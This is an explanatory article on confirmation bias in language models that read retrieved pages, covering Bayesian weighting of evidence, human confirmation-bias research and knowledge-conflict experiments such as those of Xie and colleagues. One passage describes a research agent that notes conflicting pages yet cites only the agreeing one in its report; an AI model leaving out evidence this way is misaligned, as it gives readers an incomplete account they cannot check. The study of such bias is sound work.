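# Confirmation bias toward memory-consistent pages when language models read many sources

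## Memory, retrieved pages and confirmation bias: the terms needed

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, called its memory, or from documents retrieved by a search. Search assistants and research tools combine the two, which can disagree. Confirmation bias toward memory-consistent pages is a model's tendency to give a page extra weight because it agrees with the answer the model already had. The term "confirmation bias" comes from the psychology of human reasoning, and *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to retrieved evidence. Developers add retrieval largely because a model's memory can be outdated or wrong from the start. A model that favours pages matching its memory will therefore tend to resist correction when its memory is wrong.

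### How a model comes to hold an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Formally, training increases the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the training text. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them separately. If thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, a model that predicts those documents well must assign "Paris" a high probability where they name the capital. The model answers a question in the same way, by producing a continuation for which p(answer | question) is high. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the resulting knowledge as statistical associations between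 tokens, held in parameters that remain a black box.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model of about 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on wordings it had not seen, so that repeating a memorised sentence would not help. The model first learned which attribute values were common overall. Its progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people to learn, and it began to attach particular facts to particular names only after the stall. Earlier work that Zucchet and colleagues summarise suggests that, in a trained model, early attention layers combine the parts of a name into one representation, feed-forward layers use that representation much as a database uses a key, and a late attention layer picks out the attribute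 that the text calls for.

Two of their points apply to retrieval. First, they treat training as lossy compression and define knowledge as information abstracted from the form in which it appeared in the training data. A model may well have an answer, therefore, without any record of its source. Second, they found that as soon as the model could recall facts about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in its training data. A confident answer from memory may not rest on any fact the model learned. The experiment used a tiny model and invented people, so it is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often current commercial models make them.

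### Pages in the context, and agents that fetch their own

Retrieval gives the model a second source of information without changing its parameters. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. The model then computes p(answer | question, pages). Whatever in the parameters made an answer likely without the pages still affects the result when the pages are present, and this basic design does not separate what the model read from what it had already learned.

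A research agent is a language model that issues its own searches, opens pages and writes a cited report. *DeepTRACE* (2025) contrasts the iterative workflow of these agents with the static pipeline of older retrieval systems, and *AgentIR* (2026) reports that a hard task often takes more than 20 retrieval turns. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), agent designs increasingly converge on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Such products are widespread, and *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven, including the research tools of OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, xAI and Alibaba.

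The difference between the two designs that matters for studying bias is who picks the pages. When an experimenter or a search engine gives a model three pages, all three are in its context, so bias can only affect how the model uses them. An agent writes the query and chooses which results to open. Its earlier output therefore partly determines the evidence for its later output, and an answer it learned in training can affect the search before it reads any pages.

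### The four terms, and a bridge

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model when a bridge opened, without supplying any pages, and the model answers 1931. A search then returns three pages about the bridge. One gives the year as 1931 and two give it as 1932.

The model's *parametric belief* is the answer it holds from training, before it reads any page. Researchers cannot observe this belief directly, so they usually measure it by the *closed-book answer*, the answer the model gives without any pages. Here the closed-book answer is 1931. A *memory-consistent page* is a retrieved page that supports the closed-book answer, as the 1931 page does. A *dissenting page* supports a different answer, as both 1932 pages do. A page that discusses the bridge's design but gives no opening date is neither. If the model had replied that it did not know, there would be no closed-book answer, so neither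 term would apply to any page.

A page is "memory-consistent" if it agrees with a particular model's closed-book answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the bridge opened in 1932, the memory-consistent page is wrong, and a model that accepts it has missed two chances to correct its answer. If the bridge opened in 1931 and the other two pages copied a mistake from the same guidebook, the model is right to reject them. The labels are the same in both cases, but every label would flip for a second model whose closed-book answer is 1932. A page's label can also change between two versions of one product, so it is worth checking which model an experiment used and when.

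A closed-book answer is also an imperfect measure of what a model has stored, because the model may fail to produce a fact it has encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the original text leading up to it, supplied the missing name or date in more than half of its gradable attempts. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly in a majority of attempts, with two of the questions asking for the fact in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both recent models at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, they failed the test for knowing on 25–33% of them. Across the models tested, switching reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that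 were encoded but not known without it.

So the bridge model might hold 1932 in its parameters and still answer 1931 when the question is worded a certain way, or answer 1931 immediately but 1932 after some reasoning. If an experimenter ran the closed-book test under one setting and the retrieval test under another, they could label pages according to an answer the model would no longer give.

The format of a question can also affect whether a model recalls a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through the training of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B. It tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept one shared record of each fact, a fact it could produce in one format should have turned up in any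 other format it was competent at. In 47.9% of the testable cases for the smaller model, and 50.3% for the larger, the fact had not appeared by the expected point in training. Facts that the models could generate freely usually carried over to the other formats, but facts they could only pick out from a list often did not. This is mildly reassuring for experiments that elicit memory with an open question and test with multiple choice, and less so for experiments that use the opposite order. The percentages are not error rates for closed-book tests of finished products, because the study followed facts during training and neither model is near the frontier.

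### Confirmation bias in people

Accounts of confirmation bias in psychology usually begin with Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, which does not use the phrase. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it conformed. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "increasing in steps of two", and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18. These sets also fit the actual rule, so the students could not have discovered their mistake by testing more sets like them.

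Six students announced the right rule at the first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one and one never announced any. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that went against the reason the student had in mind by the number that fitted it. This ratio averaged 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8 on average compared with fewer than 4.

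Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the decades of research that followed. He defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis, and he stresses that it is usually unwitting. His examples show bias in seeking, interpreting and recalling evidence, which can occur separately. In *seeking*, people asked to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert chose questions to which an extrovert would answer yes. In *interpreting*, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test, and the group that believed she came from a well-off family rated her above her school grade while the other group rated her below it. In *recalling*, people who had seen evidence against a theory they favoured remembered it as more favourable to the theory than it was. Nickerson also describes people giving less weight to information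 against a belief, in that they are less receptive to it than to information for the belief and readier to explain it away. This difference in weight is the closest to what experiments with retrieved pages try to measure.

Klayman and Ha, whose 1987 analysis Nickerson discusses, interpreted the 1960 result more charitably. They argued that testing cases one expects to fit is often a sensible strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than the guesses. If the true rule were narrower, the same strategy would soon expose the error. Nickerson accepts much of this but keeps the word "bias" because people seldom seem to choose a test to prove themselves wrong.

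*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of Wason's test on eleven language model configurations, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. With the basic instructions, Gemini found the hidden rule in 73% of games and GPT-4o, an older model, in 11%. Both mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess, with ratios of opposing to fitting tests of 0.66 and 0.25 respectively. These results show how a model tests a guess it has just made, but not how it treats a page that contradicts something it learned in training.

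### What the term claims about a model

A model shows confirmation bias when it gives a retrieved page more weight than an equally good dissenting page because the first agrees with its parametric belief. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, and establishing it requires showing that the model still treats pages differently when they are equally good and differ only in whether they agree with its closed-book answer. The bridge model's final answer of 1931 is not enough evidence, because the 1931 page might come from a better archive or be clearer.

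The claim concerns only whether a model behaves in a confirmatory way, not whether it wants to be right or minds being contradicted. Psychologists also describe confirmation bias without such motives. Nickerson separates motivated bias, in which people defend a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form that appears when they have no stake in the answer. He also reports the psychologist Jonathan Evans's view that people behave in confirmatory ways without intending to, because they cannot think how to falsify a hypothesis.

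The word "belief" is more contentious. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria that an internal representation would have to meet before it could usefully count as a belief, and accepts that language models may contain nothing that meets them. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) thinks it natural to speak loosely of what a model believes but urges caution, because the word normally applies to creatures that engage with the world, find something out and adjust what they do. He adds that less caution is needed as developers add capabilities to a model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that describing highly capable models as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well, which was not clearly true of early models, but it does not address the philosophical question. The term "parametric belief"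 assumes less than any of these positions, requiring only that a model gives a reasonably stable answer when it has no pages to read.

Some researchers use "confirmation bias" for a different effect. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines it as a model's tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of the user's prompt, which is close to what others call sycophancy. The two effects can favour different answers. If a user asks why the bridge's opening in 1932 drew such crowds, deference to the prompt favours 1932, while a bias toward memory favours 1931.

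### Where belief can act

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, divides their work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. A parametric belief can enter this sequence at three points.

Confirmation bias can affect what the agent searches for and opens. An agent whose closed-book answer is 1931 might search for "bridge opened 1931", get results that feature that year prominently, and open the one page that gives it. The pages that give 1932 never enter its context, so the agent sees only one side of the evidence, even if it weighs what it reads fairly.

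Confirmation bias can affect how the model weighs what it has read. In this case, all three pages are in the context and the model still settles on 1931, perhaps treating the two pages that contradict that date as mistaken without any grounds. A system that receives its pages from outside can make this error as easily as an agent can.

The bias can also affect what the model writes. The agent may open all three pages and even record the conflict in its working notes, yet give 1931 in the finished report, cite the page that agrees and leave out the other two. The parallel with human recall is loose, since a model doesn't need to remember a page that is still in its context. But the reader is similarly left without the conflicting evidence, and can't tell from the report whether the agent failed to find it, discounted it or left it out.

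## When favouring pages that match memory is a mistake

Suppose the bridge model still answers 1931 after reading one page that supports that date and two that contradict it. The answer may be reasonable, because the model's training may have given it strong enough evidence for 1931 to outweigh the pages. The model may also have shown confirmation bias by giving the contradicting pages too little weight. Or it may have counted the same evidence twice, because the 1931 page repeats text the model had already learned from. Double counting is also a mistake, but a model can make it while treating every page alike. The answer is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a calculation.

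### What each page should do to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use its odds form, which suits a choice between two answers:

P(1931 | page) / P(1932 | page) = [P(page | 1931) / P(page | 1932)] × [P(1931) / P(1932)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, the reader's belief before seeing the page. Prior odds of 4 to 1 for 1931 mean a probability of 80% if 1931 and 1932 are the only possible years. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the page is to contain what it does if the bridge opened in 1931 than if it opened in 1932. A ratio above 1 raises the odds for 1931, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If errors on different pages are independent, the reader multiplies by one ratio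 for each page.

If each source is right 75% of the time on such two-way questions, its page favours the year it states by a factor of 3, since 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. The agreeing page then multiplies the odds for 1931 by 3, and each dissenting page divides them by 3.

| How much the pages count | Odds for 1931 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Every page counts for 3 | 4 × 3 / (3 × 3) = 1.33 | 57% |
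| Each dissenting page counts for only 1.5 | 4 × 3 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 5.33 | 84% |
| The agreeing page repeats training text and counts for 1 | 4 × 1 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 | 31% |
| One dissenting page copies the other and counts for 1 | 4 × 3 / (3 × 1) = 4 | 80% |

With equal weights, an unbiased reader keeps 1931 even though two of the three pages give 1932. A reader who halves the factor for dissenting pages gives the same answer with unjustified confidence, so a test that records only answers would miss the bias. If the agreeing page repeats training text, the reader should switch to 1932. A model that overlooks the repetition will stay at 57% for 1931 and keep the less probable year without having favoured any page. If instead both 1932 pages come from one guidebook, they count as a single page and 1931 is a safe answer.

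More generally, if each page has a ratio of L and the dissenting pages outnumber the agreeing ones by k, the remembered answer remains more likely as long as its prior odds exceed L to the power k. For the bridge, the prior odds must exceed 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. With three more dissenting pages than agreeing ones, they would have to exceed 27 to 1, or about 96%.

Siding with memory against a majority of pages therefore does not show bias by itself. A test for bias has to hold the quality of the pages and the strength of the prior fixed. An experimenter can fix quality by editing one page so that it gives 1931 in one version and 1932 in the other. To allow for the prior, the experimenter can ask the model for a probability before and after it reads each version and compare the changes in odds. Comparing percentage points would mislead, because an unbiased reader who starts at 80% for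 1931 should rise to 92% after one agreeing page and fall to 57% after one dissenting page. The dissenting page moves the probability almost twice as far, though the reader still answers 1931 either way.

### Whether surprising evidence deserves less weight

People also give less credit to evidence that contradicts their beliefs, and some of the researchers who documented this thought it partly reasonable. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed two purported studies to 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. One study seemed to confirm that the death penalty deters crime, and the other seemed to refute it. Both groups rated the study that supported their own side as more convincing, and their beliefs moved further apart. Later work suggests that this polarization is less common than the biased ratings. *Effects of Evidence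 on Attitudes* (1996) found that reading mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently.

Scientists do something similar. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both the students and the scientists rated reports as higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the size of this difference depended on how strongly they held the belief.

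In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Kelly quotes Lord and colleagues defending their student subjects' ratings. Lord and colleagues think it reasonable to give more credence to studies that fit a truth one knows or strongly assumes. They would criticise the students only for holding their original convictions more firmly than the evidence allowed. Applied to the bridge, the reasoning would go as follows.

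1. Pages differ in quality, and a reader often cannot see how good a page is.
2. Good pages state the truth more often than bad ones.
3. The reader already has good evidence that the bridge opened in 1931.
4. A page that gives 1932 is therefore more likely to be a bad page than one that gives 1931.
5. The reader should therefore let the 1932 page change the odds by less.

Step 4 follows from the first three, but step 5 does not follow from step 4. Suppose half of all pages about the bridge are careful and always right, and the other half give one of the two years, chosen by coin toss. A random page is then right 75% of the time, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3 in the table. With prior odds of 4 to 1, the reader should give a page that says 1931 a 62% chance of being careful, and a page that says 1932 a 29% chance. So the reader is right to rate the dissenting page as the worse source.

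The ratio of 3, however, already allows for the chance that the page is careless. If the reader uses the 29% to recalculate a dissenting page's ratio, it falls to 1.8, while the agreeing page's ratio rises to 4.2. After all three pages, the probability of 1931 is then 84% instead of 57%, because the reader has counted the belief in 1931 both as the prior and in grading every page. Rating a dissenting page as low quality is therefore only weak evidence of bias. Changing the odds less for such a page is much better evidence.

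Kelly reaches the same conclusion through a puzzle he credits to Saul Kripke. Someone who believes a claim can infer that any evidence against it is misleading, so ignoring that evidence seems sensible. Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's solution, which is that the new evidence may remove the justification for the belief, and with it the justification for calling the evidence misleading.

Kelly also objects that if two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, a dogmatist will believe whichever one he happened to consult first, although the evidence is the same in either order. The objection extends to the milder view of Lord and colleagues that a justified belief permits some discounting of opposing evidence. It applies directly to a language model, because training text always comes before retrieved pages. If the 1932 pages had been in the training data and the 1931 page in the search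 results, a model that favours pages matching its memory would have chosen 1932. Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids the problem, because the result is the same in any order.

Kelly defends closer scrutiny of opposing evidence. He notes that in experiments like the one on capital punishment, people typically thought harder about the study that contradicted them and often found real weaknesses in it. He imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates, who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. Cebes would be dogmatic to reject the argument only because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief makes him look harder and he finds an equivocation, he has a reason that would be just as good coming from someone who believed in immortality. Similarly, a model could properly reject the page giving 1932 because it dates the opening of an approach road, not the bridge.

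A reader who looks for flaws mainly in dissenting pages will find more of them there, even if the agreeing pages have just as many. Kelly concludes that anyone who knows about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it has protected. An experimenter could test a model for it by putting the same flaw into an agreeing page and a dissenting page and comparing how often the model points it out in each.

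Jern and colleagues identify another legitimate reason for readers to respond differently to the same evidence. Two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is. They reasonably draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player, because the likelihood ratio depends on who is playing white. If they differed only in how probable they first thought the hypothesis was, and the evidence depended only on the hypothesis, both would have to change their beliefs in the same direction.

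Their main example reconstructs the capital punishment study. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80% confident that the expert consensus says it does not. She assumes that a study has a 90% chance of supporting the truth if the consensus is correct, but only a 50% chance if the consensus is wrong, because researchers' own views will then distort the results. If Alice is right about deterrence, the consensus is probably wrong and studies should often conflict. If she is wrong, they should mostly agree. Seeing one study on each side therefore raises her confidence from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite views, becomes more confident that the death penalty does not deter crime.

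Jern and colleagues claim only that the published results cannot rule out that the students reasoned this way. In their simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, the simulated readers' beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the set-up. The defence therefore requires the reader to hold a particular background belief, which an experimenter can look for. A model that had learned that a guidebook misprinted the date as 1932 would be right to give little weight to pages that might have copied it. It should still give full weight to a page that gives the date as 1932 but draws on a newspaper from the opening day.

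### Whether a model's confidence can serve as the prior

These calculations assume that the model's 80% prior is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% are correct. Suppose the bridge model assigns 80% but is right on only 60% of such questions. The prior odds should then be 1.5 to 1, and the same three pages should lower the probability of 1931 to 33%. The year 1931 stays ahead only if the calibrated prior is above 75%, so the model should give up its answer if it is overconfident by more than five percentage points.

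A model's stated confidence in one setting may be wrong in another, since Zucchet and colleagues found overconfidence and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning affects recall. Models can also make the opposite mistake of trusting false pages too readily, as some did in the ClashEval experiments. It would be safer to run a closed-book test on many similar questions, group the answers by stated confidence, and use the share of correct answers in each group as the prior.

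Another approach is to remove the prior. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models logic problems about invented things with made-up names, so that no remembered fact could favour an answer. Each problem began with some general rules and a hypothesis. New facts then arrived one at a time, and after each one the model answered whether the hypothesis held. The study compared accuracy after facts that supported a model's previous "yes" with accuracy after facts that defeated it.

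On problems about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts, and its accuracy was 94 percentage points higher after supporting facts. For Qwen3-32B, this gap was 67 points without extended reasoning and under 1 point with it. Reasoning did not reliably remove the gap, since GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points. It correctly described 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but revised its answer correctly after only 20% of them.

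A well-founded prior can't excuse these failures, because the rules determine the right answer. It is less clear that they show bias in how the model weighs evidence. After a supporting fact the model only has to say "yes" again, while a defeating fact requires it to change its answer. A model that always repeated itself would have a gap of 100 points without weighing anything. The order of the questions also mattered. One of the Gemma 4 models had no gap until Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of each fact before asking for the answer, and then the gap was 26 points. The belief in this experiment is also something the model said a moment earlier, which may behave differently from an answer it learned in training.

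### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) avoided the problem of an unknown prior by stating the prior in the prompt. They described a hidden fact with two possible values and gave the model six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. Across cases, the reports from one source ranged from having independent errors to being exact repeats. The prompt gave all the relevant numbers, so Shao and colleagues could compute the correct probability and compare it with the model's answer.

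Copying is often partial. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if they are exact repeats. At the two intermediate levels of copying, they counted as 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports.

Out of 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the exact probability by more than 0.001 only twice, and GPT-6.1 Sol only once. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three exact repeats as about 2.9 independent reports. The two accurate models used some reasoning before answering, while Haiku ran with reasoning switched off, so the difference could come from the model or the setting.

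A simple instruction to count each source once did not help every model. When the reports were independent, it made Opus and Sol less accurate because they followed it and discarded good evidence. It also made Haiku less accurate on independent reports, but more accurate when the reports were exact repeats.

GPT-6 Luna, which also ran without reasoning, had a different fault: it gave too little weight to the reports in general, and its most common answer was the prior from the prompt. On a logarithmic scale, it responded to the evidence at about 28% of full strength. A reader who did the same with the pages about the bridge would change the odds by a factor of about 1.4 per page instead of 3, and would finish at 75% for 1931. This reader stays too close to the remembered answer without favouring the page that agrees with it. An experimenter can tell this general conservatism from confirmation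 bias by checking whether agreeing pages also move the model too little.

The near-perfect results depended on giving the models exact figures. When Shao and colleagues described the degree of copying in words instead, Opus matched the full-information probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Some loss was inevitable because the descriptions did not contain enough information to calculate the exact probability. Real search results rarely include even that much information about where a page got its facts, and models sometimes treat paraphrases of one page as independent support.

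The experiment also doesn't show whether models discount a page that repeats their own training text. Every report in it had a source label, which an answer from memory may lack. 1931 stays ahead of the two dissenting pages only if the agreeing page still multiplies the odds by more than 2.25, so even partial overlap with the training text could change which answer the model should give. A page published after training ended can still overlap, because it may copy an older one. Researchers can search published training data for the page's wording and for earlier versions of the same claim, but for most commercial models only the developer could make that check.

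## Experiments with one agreeing and one dissenting page

The most direct experiment on confirmation bias gives a model two pages of similar quality, one memory-consistent and one dissenting, and records which answer it chooses. Xie and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023 and concluded that language models have a strong confirmation bias. Earlier researchers had studied the simpler question of whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, and had reached different answers.

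### Swapped names in 2021 and 2022

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany".

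To measure this, they introduced the *memorization ratio*, which later experiments adopted:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes responses that give neither answer. A ratio of 0% means the model always chose the passage's answer over the original, and 100% means it never did.

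Longpre and colleagues further trained versions of T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a single passage. A model trained on real search questions returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75%. On questions resembling the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

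Much of this memory came from the question-answering training itself. For the model trained on search questions, the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% on the rest. Models that had trained with less relevant passages also ignored the altered passage more often. These models had learned that passages often lack the answer, so their reliance on memory was partly a habit that was reasonable in training but not in this test.

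Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, objected that real systems read many passages, not one. They gave a T5-based model 100 Wikipedia passages per question. When they replaced the answer everywhere it appeared, the model relied almost entirely on the passages, with a memorization ratio of 3.6% on the search questions and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

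The result changed when Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer. The model then gave the original answer on 52% of the search questions and the substitute on 25%, a memorization ratio of about 68%. On the trivia questions, it gave the original on 59% and the substitute on 15%, a ratio of about 80%. They concluded that models use memory to settle disagreements between passages. A year later, Xie and colleagues described a similar pattern as confirmation bias.

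However, their test could not establish that memory was the cause. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passages in front of it, so the original answer was not necessarily the one it would have given without them. Across all the search questions, about 71% of the model's answers differed from those of a closed-book T5 model trained on the same data. The model's answers also depended heavily on a few passages. Altering the quarter that it scored highest changed about 30% of its answers, while altering a random quarter changed 8%. Altering a random half could therefore leave the most influential passages unchanged. The preference for the original answer also weakened when the alternative was more realistic than a random name.

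### How Xie and colleagues built the two pages

Xie and colleagues suspected that crude editing of dissenting passages had made models appear more resistant to them than they were. If someone changes "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. They therefore had a language model write each dissenting passage from scratch.

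The experiments tested eight models, including the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, such as who produced a film. Others came from StrategyQA, a set of 2,290 true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning. The procedure had five steps.

1. The model answered each question without any pages and wrote a passage of background supporting its answer. This passage became the agreeing page. Xie and colleagues discarded questions on which the model said it did not know, but kept those it got wrong.
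2. They chose a rival answer. On PopQA, this was the correct answer if the model had been wrong, and a false answer of the same type if it had been right. On StrategyQA, it was simply the opposite answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting the rival.
3. A separate language model checked whether each passage really supported its answer, and Xie and colleagues dropped the question if either passage failed. A manual check of 200 examples found this filter 99% accurate.
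4. The model under test read only its own passage and answered again. If its answer changed, they dropped the question. On PopQA this happened with 3.9% of GPT-4's answers and 16.6% of those from Vicuna-33B, an open model.
5. The model read both passages in random order and chose between its closed-book answer, the rival and "uncertain".

These filters left 9,544 PopQA questions for GPT-4 and 7,947 for ChatGPT. They ensured that both passages were relevant but also removed many of the models' weaker beliefs. An unbiased reader should keep a firm belief more often than a weak one, so the remaining questions would tend to produce a higher memorization ratio even without bias.

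The final step used multiple choice because a free answer can mention both possibilities, which makes it hard to score. However, multiple choice cannot show whether a model would have reported the disagreement to a user. Xie and colleagues calculated the ratio as f_m / (f_m + f_c), where f_m is how often the model chose its memory answer and f_c is how often it chose the rival, so the ratio leaves out "uncertain" responses. This omission hardly matters on PopQA, where ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 0.6% of the time and GPT-4 5.3%. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT chose it 33.7% of the time, so its ratio there describes only two-thirds of its responses.

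The ratio also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. For a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France, the agreeing passage named Paris and the dissenting one named Néma. For a question about who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the agreeing passage named Martin Ransohoff and the dissenting one correctly named Otto Preminger. A model that kept its memory answer both times would be right about France and wrong about the film, but both choices would count the same in the ratio.

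### What the models chose

The models usually abandoned their closed-book answers when given two dissenting passages and no agreeing one. ChatGPT's memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model kept its answer even though all the evidence dissented. They found an understandable cause in 34 of them, such as an ambiguous passage or a claim that contradicted common sense.

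Adding an agreeing passage made a large difference.

| Model | PopQA, two dissenting pages | PopQA, one page on each side | StrategyQA, one page on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 45.9% | 87.0% |
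| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 51.7% | 53.1% |

This rise should be expected even without confirmation bias, although Xie and colleagues cite it as evidence of that bias. A reader with no memory who followed the majority of pages, and chose at random when they were tied, would go from 0% to 50%, a larger rise than ChatGPT's.

Comparing the ratios with 50% is a more useful test, and on PopQA the preference for memory is modest. The eight models average 54%, and only GPT-4 is above 60%. ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B chose the rival answer more often than their own. On StrategyQA the average is 65%, and no model falls below 50%. "Strong confirmation bias" therefore fits some of these results, but not ChatGPT's on PopQA.

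A memorization ratio above 50% does not prove bias, because 50% is neutral only for a reader with no reason to trust its memory. Two equally good pages on opposite sides cancel out, so the bridge model, with prior odds of 4 to 1, should still answer 1931. An unbiased reader with well-founded beliefs could have a ratio close to 100%.

PopQA allows a rough check on how reliable the models' remembered answers were. The rival answer was correct whenever the model's own was wrong, so the share of correct closed-book answers gives the average prior probability that the model's answer was the correct one. Before filtering, GPT-4 was right on 51% of the PopQA questions it answered, and ChatGPT on 50%. GPT-4 then kept its answer 65% of the time, so it seems to have relied on memory too much. ChatGPT kept its answer 43% of the time and seems to have relied on memory too little.

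This check has two weaknesses. The filters may have changed the share of correct answers, and an average can hide differences in confidence. For example, a model that was 60% sure of its answer on two-thirds of the questions and about 33% sure on the rest would be right about half the time, yet it could still properly keep its answer on two-thirds of the questions. Calculating the ratio separately for right and wrong closed-book answers would help, because a bias that causes errors should keep the ratio high when the closed-book answer is wrong.

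The preference for memory also depended on the subject's popularity. Xie and colleagues grouped the PopQA questions by how many people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page each month. For the most popular entities, GPT-4's ratio reached about 80%. The researchers suggest that facts about these entities appear more often in training data, so models form stronger beliefs about them and show a stronger confirmation bias.

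The first two parts of that explanation would be enough without the third. If GPT-4 is more often right about famous people and places, it should keep more of its answers about them. The competing answers to these questions would also more often be false claims like the Néma one. To find out whether popularity increases bias, an experimenter would have to compare how much a similar page changes the model's odds on famous subjects and on obscure ones.

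Another of their tests does not depend on the 50% comparison. They shortened one of ChatGPT's two PopQA passages to a bare answer and left the other intact. Shortening the dissenting passage reduced the share of rival answers from 56.7% to 18.8% and raised the odds of a memory answer over a rival one from 0.75 to 4.25. Shortening the agreeing passage had almost no effect, with memory answers going from 42.7% to 43.9% and the odds from 0.75 to 0.80.

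ChatGPT therefore needed detail to accept a dissenting answer but not to keep its own. This is the study's best evidence of unequal treatment, and it comes from the model whose overall ratio looked least biased. But bias may not be the cause, because the agreeing passage contained only what the model had recalled. Shortening that passage may have removed no new evidence, whereas shortening the dissenting one removed details the model did not already have.

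### The order of the pages

Xie and colleagues tested whether page order affected the answers of four models, which it would not if the models judged pages only by their content. Llama2-7B, a small open model, strongly favoured the page it read last. It chose its memory answer on 33.3% of PopQA questions when the agreeing page came first and on 82.8% when the dissenting page came first.

Testing both orders separates the effect of position from the preference for memory. Suppose agreement with memory multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by m, and appearing last multiplies them by p. The odds of the memory answer are then m / p when the agreeing page comes first and m × p when it comes last. Multiplying the two observed odds and taking the square root gives m. Dividing the second by the first and taking the square root gives p.

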